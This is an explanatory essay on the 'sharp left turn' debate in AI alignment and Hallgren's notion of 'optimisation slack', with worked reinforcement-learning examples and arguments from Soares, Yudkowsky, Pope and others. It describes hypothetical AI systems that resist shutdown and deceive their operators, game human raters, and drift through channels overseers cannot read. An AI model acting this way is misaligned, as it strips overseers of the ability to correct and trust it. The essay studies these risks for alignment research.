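# Optimisation slack in learned systems and the sharp left turn debate

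## What is the sharp left turn, and why would it happen?

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in which an AI system becomes competent in fields far from anything in its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it fails to carry over. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the prediction under that name in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). The definition on LessWrong, the web forum that hosts much of the debate, also specifies that the properties that fail are ones that held at earlier stages of training.

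If Soares is right, developers could test a system carefully, find it well behaved, and lose control of it afterwards. He ranks this among the most central technical problems in the field. He doesn't think it is unusually hard for a scientific problem, and attributes his pessimism to how few people are working on it.

### The terms

A system's capabilities are what it is able to do, whatever it is trying to achieve. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its designers intended. For example, a taxi driver who knows every street can use that knowledge to reach the station quickly, or to take a longer route and run up the fare. The driver is equally capable in both cases, but is better aligned with the passenger, who stands in for the designer, when taking the quick route.

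Generalisation is how far a trained property carries over to situations unlike those in training. Driving generalises well, since somebody who learned in a small hatchback can manage a van within an hour. Distribution shift is a change between the situations a system trained on and those it later meets, as when a driver from a quiet town starts work in a capital city. The shift is self-generated when the learner causes it. For example, if all the taxi drivers in a town discover the same shortcut, the back street fills with taxis, and the drivers then face traffic that their own discovery created.

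An outer loop is a process that selects or corrects learners, and an inner loop is the faster learning inside each learner. For example, a licensing office that reviews every driver's record once a year is an outer loop, and what a driver learns on each trip is part of the inner loop. Evolution is also an outer loop, with the learning an animal does in its lifetime as the inner loop. In machine learning, the usual outer loop is gradient descent, a procedure that runs a neural network on examples, measures its error with a formula called the loss function, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. One dispute is whether such a network also learns by some faster means of its own.

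### Why abilities would travel and goals would not

Soares guesses that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that this system will more or less on its own threaten the whole world. It probably won't need training on the most skilled things it does, just as humans reached the Moon without natural selection having selected them for rocket engineering.

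Soares bases his explanation on the idea of an attractor, a state that many different starting points lead to. For example, a marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. Soares thinks good reasoning is an attractor. In his view, very different training tasks all teach the same lessons about how to form accurate beliefs and choose actions that work, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as a few laws of arithmetic underlie every sum. He also points out that natural selection produced general intelligence without foresight, which is easier to explain if many starting points lead to it.

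Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky holds much the same view. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with at least the breadth of human competence). In it, he proposes that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, but he sees no similarly simple core of alignment.

The attractor determines how a mind reasons, but not its objective. In Soares's terms, the objective is a free parameter, which can take any value without disrupting the rest of the system, just as route-finding works equally well for any destination. So the pull towards good reasoning during training does not also determine the system's objective, and Soares knows of no equally strong pull towards the objectives that people would choose.

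The argument so far would leave alignment roughly where training put it, but Soares also expects the move towards better reasoning to damage existing alignment. A capable system has reasons to want certain things as means to almost any final aim. The most obvious is to keep running, because it can achieve nothing once switched off. Training it to accept shutdown gives it a habit that conflicts with this reasoning, and Soares expects the reasoning to override the habit. Yudkowsky compares this to training a machine that has learned arithmetic to believe that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The lesson might hold on familiar problems but would very likely fail on new ones.

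This claim assumes more than the claim that there is no attractor for goals. It assumes that the system reasons about distant consequences, and that its willingness to be shut down was added on top of its goals rather than being one of them. A system whose actual goal was deference would not obviously face the same conflict. Yudkowsky replies that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down without also trying to bring the shutdown about. One group's failure is some evidence that such an agent is hard to specify, but weaker evidence about what training would produce.

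Neither man says much about how ordinary training would cause the turn. *Sharp Left Turn*, a reader's review of Soares's post, suggests a way it could happen in reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Early on, the network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. Changes that make it better at reaching goals raise its score, so training pushes it towards becoming a single coherent agent. Agents with quite different goals might score as well as the loose collection did, or better, and training doesn't favour the agent that keeps the earlier goals. The reviewer admits to not having worked on the problem and offers no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that training does follow this route, only an argument that it could.

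One objection is that training corrects goals as well as skills, so the two should improve together. In a follow-up post, Soares paraphrases a version from the researcher Vivek Hebbar, in which each training step teaches the system a little about how to achieve things and a little about what to achieve. With a good enough measure of success, one could then keep training until the system was both capable and aligned. Soares answers that this assumes all the system's gains come from training steps, and he expects many of them to come from elsewhere. He notes that a huge number of the things modern people can do are recorded in their culture and textbooks, not in their genes. An AI that accumulated knowledge in a comparable way would get more capable between corrections, without the improvement in alignment that each correction was supposed to bring.

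If nearly all capability gains come through training steps, Hebbar's objection is strong, and the remaining worry is the quality of the training signal. But if large gains can come between steps, even a perfect signal might arrive too late. Soares supports his expectation of such gains with the human case alone, and does not estimate how large they would be in an AI.

### What reality corrects

Yudkowsky's distinctive contribution is about the feedback a learner gets when it holds a false belief. As he writes in *AGI Ruin*, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions." A taxi driver who believes a lane goes through to the high street finds a brick wall at the end of it. In a neural network, a false belief causes prediction error, which gradient descent reduces in a way that fits with everything else the network has learned about the world.

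The world does not correct a learner's goals in this way. Suppose the licensing office checks its drivers by sending inspectors who all know the town. A driver who always takes the shortest route and a driver who takes it only when the passenger would notice a detour will build up the same record. The dishonest driver isn't mistaken about anything, and the longer route still reaches the destination, so nothing on the road corrects the behaviour. The office will learn of the difference only when a stranger to the town gets in. Yudkowsky argues more generally that a great many goals agree with the intended one on any limited set of test cases and depart from it elsewhere, and that nothing in the world outside those cases pushes the learner from one goal to another.

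Yudkowsky thinks developers cannot include the most dangerous of the missing cases in training, because they cannot let a system try to kill its operators and then penalise it. They have to train the system at a safe level of capability and rely on what it learns still holding at a dangerous one. He adds that an increase in intelligence is itself a large distribution shift, because a more intelligent system has options, both in the world and in its own thinking, that never arose before.

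Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, connects this to the self-generated kind of shift. A species that invents science keeps creating situations that its ancestors never met. Its methods of finding things out still work there, because experiments succeed or fail whatever the subject, but it has no comparable test for whether an outcome is good. Soares and Yudkowsky both use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, yet the humans it produced invented contraception. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a single data point, though he regards it as the only relevant one.

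The contrast may be less clear-cut than he suggests. In the comments under Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), a collection of arguments on both sides, one reader objected that developers also train models on data about human preferences. A model is therefore penalised for departing from those preferences, just as it is for false beliefs, and the reader saw no reason to think one penalty was weaker than the other. Another reader replied that the correction comes from the loss function, which does not capture what people want, because deceiving the human raters also raises the ratings.

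A third commenter went further, arguing that if developers notice a faulty feedback signal and replace it, their own judgment becomes the signal that counts, and people often can't tell that something went wrong even in hindsight. A sensible reply was that people are mostly inconsistent about borderline matters, and would reliably say they don't want to be killed if they understood the plan in front of them. That condition is hard to meet, because a system much more capable than its overseers can produce plans they don't understand.

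After this exchange, Yudkowsky can still claim a difference of degree between feedback about goals and feedback about beliefs. Developers do use feedback about goals, but people have to construct it, and it is limited by their understanding. Nearly any task provides feedback about beliefs without that work. This difference is enough for his argument, but how far alignment would lag behind capabilities depends on the quality of the supervision, which we can't determine from an argument this abstract.

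### The OpenMind example and the problem of testing

Soares illustrates the turn with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds, and find it easy to make them pursue objectives described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for keeping side effects small. The systems also learn to answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer any other question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and that they got lucky.

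Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it to stop persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this training still works because it taught the system to think accurately. But the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system now tries to avoid shutdown, deceiving its operators when that helps.

Soares anticipates the complaint that this makes his view unfalsifiable. He says in advance that a language model's skill at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. More broadly, he expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, creating a false sense of security. He notes that chimpanzees follow human cues more readily than squirrels do, but nobody infers that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more likely than a squirrel to give up its hunger drive for the sake of its genes.

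It is legitimate to call a piece of evidence uninformative in advance, because a test result should shift opinion only to the extent that the rival views predict different results. Suppose a soundly aligned system would pass some test 97 times in 100, and a system heading for a sharp left turn would pass 95 times in 100. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of sound alignment by 97/95, or about 1.02, which barely changes them. A critic might expect shallow alignment to show flaws early, so that the second system would pass only half the time. The same pass would then multiply the odds by 97/50, or nearly two. The two sides therefore disagree about how a shallowly aligned system would behave before the turn, and each needs to explain its prediction.

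Soares's position is easy to defend for the moral dilemmas, because knowing the right answer is different from acting on it. It is harder to defend for the rest of the OpenMind list, where the systems do step aside when told to. If they do so across a wide enough range of situations, that should count as some evidence against his position, unless there is a specific reason to think the behaviour will stop.

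The policy also has a drawback, which Soares concedes. Under it, good results before the turn are little evidence for or against his model, and he calls it an inconvenient property of the model that people who are sceptical now are liable to remain so until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine the model, and so could systems crossing certain capability thresholds without a turn. Superintelligence without a turn would refute it, but too late to be of use. The thresholds are the only practical test of the three, but he doesn't specify them and hopes to recognise them when he sees them. Nobody else can therefore say whether AI systems built since 2022 have already crossed them. The prediction is falsifiable in principle but, as a whole, close to untestable before the event.

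### Three claims in one

The parts of the prediction are easier to examine than the whole. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divide it into three claims:

1. Capabilities generalise far. One system performs impressively in many domains that its developers did not train it for, with no tuning for each domain.
2. Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or reaches a qualitatively higher level.
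3. Humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it. Either they don't notice in time, or they notice and make too little progress.

Krakovna and colleagues treat two further claims as optional: that abilities in different domains improve at the same time, and that the improvement is abrupt. Either would increase the danger if true, but the threat doesn't depend on them.

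Almost all of Soares and Yudkowsky's arguments concern the first two claims. The claim about human intervention is as much about laboratories and governments as about AI systems, and someone could accept the attractor and the free parameter but still think that developers would see the trouble coming and stop. The claim that earlier alignment techniques fail sets the sharp left turn apart from other accounts of AI risk. In a later comment on the post, a co-author observed that the more widely shared account also depends on capabilities generalising far and humans failing to intervene. That account makes a weaker claim about alignment techniques, for instance that tools for inspecting a model's internals miss a case of deception, rather than that the techniques are fundamentally inadequate.

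Separating the claims also shows which parts researchers could study early. In existing systems, they can measure how far abilities carry over to new domains and whether trained behaviour carries over with them. Good results would bear on how likely each claim is, though they would not satisfy Soares.

### "Further", not "faster"

The standard slogan for the prediction is "capabilities generalise further than alignment". Soares and Yudkowsky write "further", and Byrnes often writes "farther". Perhaps because of the word "sharp", people sometimes remember it as "faster", which is a different claim.

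One property generalises further than another if it still holds in situations so unlike training that the other no longer does. This is different from generalising faster, which is about time. A driver who moves to a new city may take years to learn its streets and, over those same years, drop the honest habits that inspectors enforced in his old town. His skill has then generalised further than his honesty, but slowly. An AI could also gain abilities overnight and keep its goals intact throughout, which would be alarming for other reasons but would not be a sharp left turn.

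Yudkowsky thinks fast gains are likely, and lists this as a separate item because a sudden jump may break, all at once, many of the conditions that alignment relied on. Soares also describes capabilities improving quickly, but says he doesn't mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more intelligent. He points out that humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to do that, yet they still surpassed the other animals. Speed matters most to the claim that humans can't intervene, since a slow transition gives them longer to notice and respond. It doesn't affect whether there is an attractor for goals.

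Even the word "further" can be slightly misleading, because it suggests that the system had the intended goal during training and lost it in unfamiliar conditions. In the case Yudkowsky describes, the system never had that goal. It acquired a different one that happened to lead to the same actions on the training cases, and that goal may generalise perfectly well to situations where it leads to actions the designers don't want. Soares's wording fits this reading better, since he writes that the turn reveals the alignment to have been shallow. The distinction matters for testing, because tests might detect that an intended goal is weakening, but may not detect a goal that was wrong from the start until the cases change.

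Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), disputes the prediction, arguing that evolution differs too much from AI training for the human case to support it. Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), reverses the slogan. Millidge argues, among other things, that the data AI systems learn from already contains human values, and that a system unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad.

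## What does "optimisation slack" mean?

Optimisation slack is the room an inner learning process has before an outer process corrects it. In the taxi town, it is whatever habits, good or bad, a driver can pick up between reviews by the licensing office. Hebbar and Soares disagreed about how much a system can gain in the slack between corrections.

Jonas Hallgren, who works at Equilibria Network and Uppsala University on how groups of people and AI systems coordinate, proposed the term on 28 January 2025, in the first of his two LessWrong comments on Byrnes's review of the dispute. He suggested that how well alignment generalises depends heavily on how much slack developers allow between rounds of optimisation, and that allowing less might narrow the gap between alignment and capabilities. In his account, evolution had enormous slack, while modern machine learning has very little. Hallgren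 credited the longer part of the comment to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is one reason not to rely too heavily on its exact wording.

Hallgren returned to the idea on 16 September 2025 in a short post, *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*. In January, he had described slack as the freedom of a single optimisation process between "correction points". In the post, he defines it in terms of an inner loop and an outer one, as above. He also became more cautious. In the January comment, he suggested that reducing slack might keep a system aligned, but in the post he asks whether slack affects alignment at all and suggests experiments to find out.

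### Three gaps between learning and feedback

Hallgren describes slack as "the temporal, informational, and causal gap between learning and feedback." He doesn't define the three kinds of gap separately, but on a natural reading each can be large while the other two are small.

The temporal gap is the delay before correction arrives. Suppose the licensing office films every trip and, at the end of the year, reviews every turning with the driver, explains each mistake and has them practise until the habit changes. This feedback is detailed and effective, but it can be a year late. A driver who started taking a bad route in January has repeated it for eleven months and may have built other habits on it.

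The informational gap is what the feedback leaves out. Suppose a light turns green or red the moment a driver chooses one of eight roads, and the driver learns from it. The feedback is immediate and clearly refers to that choice, but a red light doesn't show which of the other seven roads was right. Picking out one road in eight takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, and the light supplies at most one. A green light also doesn't show whether the driver cares about the passenger or about getting a green light.

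The causal gap is the distance between the feedback and whatever produced the behaviour. Suppose a dispatcher watches every trip and corrects each bad turning at once, with full reasons, but sends the corrections to a navigation system that takes over the steering from the driver. The passenger arrives by the best route, but the driver's judgement never changes, so when the system breaks down the driver makes the same mistakes as before. Hallgren seems to have something like this in mind when he suggests measuring "the causal distance between a training signal and the cognitive structures it modifies."

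A related difficulty is credit assignment, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as working out which actions led to an outcome. If ten drivers share one bonus, they can't tell whose driving earned it, even if it is paid promptly. This gap could count as informational or causal, since the missing information is about causes, and Hallgren's wording fits either reading.

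Closing one gap may do little to close the others. An office that moves from yearly to daily reviews cuts the delay by a factor of 365, but if each review still gives only a pass or fail, the driver learns no more from each one than before.

Even closing all three would make the correction effective without making it right. If an inspector praises speeding after every street, the driver has hardly any slack but learns to drive dangerously. Byrnes made a related point in his reply to Hallgren. He agreed that continuous realignment would eliminate problems of the sharp-left-turn type, but only if AI systems always have much the same concepts, powers and ways of thinking as their human supervisors, an assumption he called dubious.

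### Byrnes's question and the temporal-difference example

Byrnes was also unsure what Hallgren meant by writing that modern systems learn with "tight feedback loops and minimal slack". He asked what exactly would control the feedback loop and the slack in o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself.

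o1 and AlphaZero are awkward cases because the tightness of the loop depends on what one counts. Gradient descent adjusts the network in small, frequent steps, so the loop is tight if one counts those adjustments. It is much looser if one counts feedback from outside the network, since o1 may write thousands of words before it reaches an answer that anyone can mark, and AlphaZero has to finish a game before it has a result to learn from.

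Hallgren answered the next day by comparing two standard reinforcement learning methods, Monte Carlo learning and temporal-difference (TD) learning. With both methods, a learner estimates how much reward it can expect from where it is. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as one taxi trip, and the return is the total reward from a given point to the end of the episode.

A Monte Carlo learner waits until the episode is over. It then moves its estimate V(s), for each situation s that it passed through, part of the way towards the return G that actually followed:

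V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. A TD learner makes a change after every step. In place of the return, it uses the reward r that it has just received plus its own estimate for the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. TD learning uses one estimate to correct another, which researchers call bootstrapping. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts that Richard Sutton proposed TD learning in 1988 to fix two weaknesses of Monte Carlo learning: it has to wait until the episode ends, and its returns are noisy because they add up random rewards over the whole episode. The TD target involves only one random step, so it is much less noisy. But it is biased, because V(s′) is the learner's current guess and not the true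 value.

In this example, Hallgren used "slack" to mean how far a system can go between checks. He concluded that TD learning has little slack because it updates so often, while Monte Carlo learning has much more, which leaves the system freer to drift from its original objective.

A small example shows the problem with this. Suppose a trainee drives the same ten streets on every trip, and an inspector gives a mark of 1 at the end of each trip and nothing before. For each street, the trainee keeps an estimate of the mark to come, starting at zero. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1.

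On the first trip, a TD learner finishes the first street, receives no reward, and looks up the estimate for the second street, which is zero. The estimate for the first street therefore changes by 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0) = 0. The same thing happens on the next eight streets. The inspector's mark arrives after the tenth street and raises that street's estimate to 0.5. In the other nine updates, the learner only compared one guess with another. The mark's influence moves back one street on each later trip, so it reaches the first street on the tenth trip.

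| Trips completed | TD estimate, last street | TD estimate, first street | Monte Carlo estimate, every street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

After ten trips, each method has made 100 updates and used ten marks from the inspector. The TD learner spread its updates over the journey but got no extra correction from outside. Slack, as Hallgren defines it in September, depends on how often a learner is corrected from outside rather than how often it updates.

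That definition can even reverse his ranking. A Monte Carlo learner's estimates don't change during a trip, whereas a TD learner can revise nine of them before the inspector gives any mark. Suppose the trainee wrongly starts with an estimate of 4 for the sixth street. On the first trip, the TD rule raises the fifth street's estimate to 2, halfway to the false figure, before the inspector has marked anything. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes this as a practical problem, because errors about later situations spread backwards through successive updates, and longer tasks make it worse. Its remedy is to group actions into chunks of h steps, so that the learner counts h real rewards before it relies on its own estimate. The term for accumulated error then shrinks from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γ^h). With γ at 0.99 and chunks of five steps, it falls from 100 to about 20. Chunking makes a TD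 learner more like a Monte Carlo learner, which by Hallgren's account should add slack.

TD learning is still a useful method because it copes well with chance, which the ten-street example leaves out. Sutton tested it on a random walk through five states, where it reached good estimates faster than Monte Carlo learning and with less data. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the two methods for training a model that estimates, partway through a robot's task, how likely the robot is to succeed. The TD version tracked progress better on LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks.

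The same work also shows that the ideal TD target and the Monte Carlo target have the same expected value. If so, the choice between them affects how smoothly a system learns from its rewards, but it can't make those rewards a better guide to what the designers want. A setting called λ moves between the two methods, giving the simplest TD rule at 0 and Monte Carlo returns at 1, but changing it never produces another mark from the inspector. To reduce the slack, the inspector would have to mark more of the streets, which would help with either method.

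Part of Hallgren's idea is still right. After many trips, the trainee's estimate for the second street sums up a long series of marks, so an update based on it indirectly passes on the inspector's past judgements. This is nearly as good as having the inspector in the car when the town is familiar, but in an unfamiliar town the estimates are guesses again, and the sharp left turn is a prediction about unfamiliar situations.

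The comparison also did not fully answer Byrnes. Hallgren added that gradient descent may have tight loops of its own while prompt engineering (the wording of instructions to a finished model) and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) introduce slack at a higher level. This offers an answer for models like o1, but AlphaZero's self-play involves neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning.

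He also argued that when optimisation processes are nested inside each other, the potential for divergence multiplies. The number of steps between the outer process's corrections can certainly multiply. If a taxi firm reviews a driver every 50 trips, and the licensing office inspects the firm after every 20 reviews, the driver makes 1,000 trips between the office's corrections. Whether drift multiplies as well depends on what the middle layer, here the firm, is correcting towards. A firm that wants what the office wants will have corrected the driver 20 times during those trips.

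### Room to drift and resource overhang

The September post uses "slack" inconsistently. Hallgren first writes that evolution left "immense slack", because a brain could learn for a lifetime before natural selection registered a single noisy result, namely whether its owner had reproduced. Shortly afterwards he describes evolution, the outer loop, as "slow, low-slack". He may have meant "high-slack", or he may be somewhat confused about where slack is located, since he defines it as something between two loops that neither has by itself.

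His treatment of culture is harder to explain as a slip. Restating Pope's argument in his own terms, Hallgren writes that culture reduced the slack between generations by letting people pass on what they had learned. By his definition, culture did not reduce slack, because selection worked no faster once people began to teach each other, and each life still provided only one noisy result. If anything, slack increased, because ideas could now develop over many lifetimes before selection had much effect on them. Hallgren's wording also implies that the human sharp left turn happened when slack fell, although he treats slack as the source of the danger. The January comments are similarly inconsistent. The first describes culture as an intermediate mechanism that helps people coordinate through shared values, while the second describes it as a process with long gaps between meaningful corrections.

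One commenter on the post suggested a partial resolution, that culture gives people much denser feedback than evolution does, and that evolution doesn't control this feedback. A boy learning to hunt might hear from his elders every day what he is doing wrong. He therefore has little slack relative to them, though he still has a great deal relative to natural selection. So a claim about slack is incomplete without the outer process it is relative to, and omitting that process causes some of the apparent contradictions about culture.

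However, this doesn't rescue the claim about slack between generations, because culture reduced waste there rather than slack. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned disappeared when it died. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope calls this kind of reserve a resource overhang, meaning that learning effort is already being made but its results are lost, so a small change can produce a large gain. He doubts that AI research has a hidden overhang on anything like the same scale.

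Suppose each driver at a taxi firm discovers 100 shortcuts over a career and passes on only one before retiring. Ten drivers, working one after another, would discover 1,000 shortcuts and leave the firm with ten. If each driver instead recorded 90 in a notebook, the firm would have 900 (assuming that no two drivers find the same ones). The notebook would use up most of the overhang, but if the licensing office still visited only once a year, the drivers would have as much room to pick up bad habits as before. Conversely, if the office inspected every trip but the firm had no notebook, the drivers would have very little room for bad habits, though most of their shortcuts would still be lost when they retired.

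A large overhang is a reason to expect the sharp left turn's jump in capabilities, whether or not anyone is supervising. Room to drift is a reason to worry that alignment will fail, even if there is no jump. So even if Pope is right that AI training has no large overhang, an AI system could still drift far between corrections. Hallgren partly recognises this when, after setting out Pope's objection, he says that the danger lies in the degree of supervision and not necessarily in generational cycles. But he still calls both slack, so a reader can easily mistake an argument against one for an argument against the other.

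A single event can change both the overhang and the room to drift, which may be why they are easy to confuse. The same commenter imagines training Agent-3, a fictional AI from the *AI 2027* forecast, to think in an internal code that isn't human language, with its copies unable to exchange notes. The developers then let the copies share. This would release an overhang, because each copy could now use what the others had worked out. If the developers couldn't read the notes, it would also create more room to drift, because ideas could spread and change among the copies without correction. The commenter counts both the computation inside the system and the information missing from the notes as slack, and so merges overhang and room to drift again.

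### Older meanings of slack

The word "slack" also has established meanings that differ from Hallgren's. In constrained optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option within fixed limits, a slack variable is the unused part of a limit. If a taxi may burn at most 50 litres of fuel in a day and a plan uses 30, the slack is 20 litres. In general, a constraint g(x) ≤ b becomes g(x) + s = b, where the slack s is zero or more. When s is zero, the plan has reached the limit. This slack is an exact number for a proposed solution. It requires no second process or delay, and it does not depend on whether anyone notices a mistake.

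On LessWrong, slack more often means freedom from pressure, especially competitive pressure. For example, a driver with savings can turn down a bad fare. *another look at slack* compares this idea with freedom in general, and distinguishes removing a constraint from having the resources to absorb it or the options to get around it. A person can have plenty of slack in this sense while closely supervised, like a well-paid driver with an inspector in the back seat.

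This second meaning had reached discussions of AI training before Hallgren used the word. In *Do mesa-optimization problems correlate with low-slack?*, sudo (2022) took more slack to mean less pressure on a system to optimise its training objective, and asked how this related to mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may have its own objective. As sudo understood it, the general view was that more slack made models safer, because pushing hard on an objective was a likely source of dangerous behaviour. But sudo suspected that more slack would also make unwanted inner objectives harder to deal with. One reply held that more optimisation might make such objectives more coherent and better hidden, but that slack was still no solution, because optimising hard is what makes an AI capable.

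Pressure and room to drift can vary separately. An office that makes a tiny correction after every trip applies little pressure and leaves its drivers little room to drift. If it instead waits a year and then suspends every driver who falls short, both the pressure and the room increase. People who say that slack makes AI safer may therefore agree entirely with people who say that it makes AI more dangerous, if by slack the first group means gentler optimisation and the second means later correction.

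### The missing formal definition

Optimisation slack in Hallgren's sense appears to have no agreed formal definition. In January 2025 he was considering several candidates, including free energy, which some neuroscientists think the brain works to minimise, and a "utility boundary", the region within which a system can optimise and still count as aligned. The utility boundary is problematic as a measure because drawing it requires already knowing which behaviour is aligned, and that is often in doubt. By September he conceded that "We don't have a good language for this yet" and was asking whether to count the unsupervised computations between rewarded actions.

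A count of that kind would capture delay and little else. The three gaps don't share a unit. Delay is measured in hours or learning steps and information in bits, while causal distance has no standard unit. It is therefore unclear whether a driver who gets a thorough review every week has more or less slack than one with a red and green light on the dashboard. The first driver waits longer for each correction but learns more from it. Each has more slack than the other in one respect, so they can't be ranked overall until someone decides how to weigh delay against detail.

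## How much slack did evolution leave, and what did humans do with it?

In an April 2023 essay, Pope roughly estimates one part of slack, the delay between natural selection's corrections, though slack as a whole has no unit. Selection corrects a species about once per generation, when some animals leave more descendants than others. Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a human generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates between corrections.

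The informational and causal gaps were also wide. Selection depends on little about an animal's life except how many of its young survived. If that number can be anything from zero to seven, it carries at most three bits of information about the 1.2 billion updates. Selection also acts on genes and can't change what an adult has learned. As Pope notes, evolution doesn't intervene when an animal is learning behaviour that will reduce its chances of reproducing.

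Evolution left humans an enormous amount of slack, but it also left plenty to every other animal that learns, so slack alone can't explain why humans reached the Moon and other apes didn't.

### Pope's calculation

Pope argues that human culture released a resource overhang by preserving some of the learning that previously was lost with each generation. He supposes that only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives through culture. If so, 120,000 of its 1.2 billion updates survive, while selection makes one update in the same period. By this estimate, rounded down, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

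These inputs are assumptions. Pope describes two updates a second as conservative, and one part in 10,000 is a deliberately low guess. He also counts one brain update as equal to one round of selection. He thinks a brain update probably accumulates more information, but a round of selection acts on a whole population and on thousands of genes at once, so treating the two as equal could make his estimate too high or too low.

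The surviving share is the easiest input to vary:

| Share of learning that survives | Updates passed on per generation, for each update by selection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Pope's figure) | 120,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 |

Even if Pope overestimated the share by a factor of 100,000, culture would still be slightly faster than genes. But similar arithmetic for chimpanzees causes a problem for his explanation. Young chimpanzees learn some of their feeding habits by watching their elders. If even one part in a million of what chimpanzees learn is passed on this way, their culture is hundreds of times faster than their genes, yet they have had nothing like the human jump. So it must also matter whether each generation improves on what it inherits, as people do when they replace an old textbook with a better one.

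Pope argues that the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly, and that the improvement made little difference until culture let learning accumulate. In his view, the learners didn't suddenly become more general or more powerful. If he is right, the human jump is no reason to expect jumps from learning systems in general.

### Three conditions for a repeat

Pope lists what AI developers would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons that humans had one:

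1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner learner whose training objective makes no mention of human values.
2. Give that learner billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process.
3. Let it run freely, without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

In the human case, the inner learner is the brain. Its objective is a mixture of prediction error and rewards such as pleasure and pain, and does not include genetic fitness. Pope compares meeting all three conditions to building cars with landmines for hubcaps. He thinks doing so would be a terrible plan even for a developer who cared only about capabilities, because it would use compute so inefficiently.

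The landmines belong to EVO-Inc., a fictional carmaker that is run by insane space clowns and whose cars sometimes explode. Pope argues that other carmakers can learn practically nothing from its record. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a running commentary on AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that if such a firm had come to dominate the market, that would be well worth knowing when deciding how far to trust carmakers.

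Mowshowitz also objects to each condition. An inner learner is just as dangerous if nobody meant to create it. The figure of billions is arbitrary, since the inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters. And things can go wrong under weak supervision as well as under none.

He uses culture as his example of weak supervision. Natural selection does constrain culture. For example, he notes that monastic communities limited their own size because their members had no children. But he thinks this constraint worked better when culture changed slowly, and that many more people now belong to cultures that are very bad at reproducing. An outer process such as natural selection can therefore leave too much slack simply because the inner process, here culture, has sped up.

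Pope answered that he meant his list to cover only a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way an AI system could become misaligned. His original wording supports this. But this narrow scope makes the list less reassuring than it seems, because a developer could avoid all three conditions and still face a sharp left turn from some other cause.

### Gains that evolution wasn't looking for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already explained the human jump differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that AI will probably improve by continuous acceleration, partly because a slightly worse version of an invention is easier to make and so comes first. Humans look like a counterexample because they diverged from chimpanzees only a few million years ago and then far outstripped them.

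Christiano replies that chimpanzee evolution was not mainly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because a chimpanzee's success depends largely on other things. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these skills but that selection never favoured. Selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mostly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing on what they know, even if the group benefits a great deal. Once circumstances change and one of these skills starts to help individuals reproduce, selection can begin to favour it and progress can be fast.

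A taxi firm that has only rewarded drivers for keeping their cars clean might find that a week of lessons cuts journey times by a third. The gain is large because nobody had been trying to shorten journeys. A firm that had always rewarded short journeys would have made such gains one at a time. Christiano thinks AI developers are like the second firm. He expects usefulness to grow fairly steadily because developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along.

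Pope argues that evolution failed to preserve what animals had already learned, while Christiano argues that it did not develop abilities they could easily have had. These explanations could both be true, and both attribute the jump to a peculiarity of natural selection. Christiano's also depends on the claim that AI developers won't overlook an easy and powerful improvement for long.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubts this claim in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He splits Christiano's argument into two claims. He assigns a 50% probability to the first, that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the second, that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. If the two were independent, the whole argument would have a 15% chance of being right, though Ngo stresses how rough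 these numbers are.

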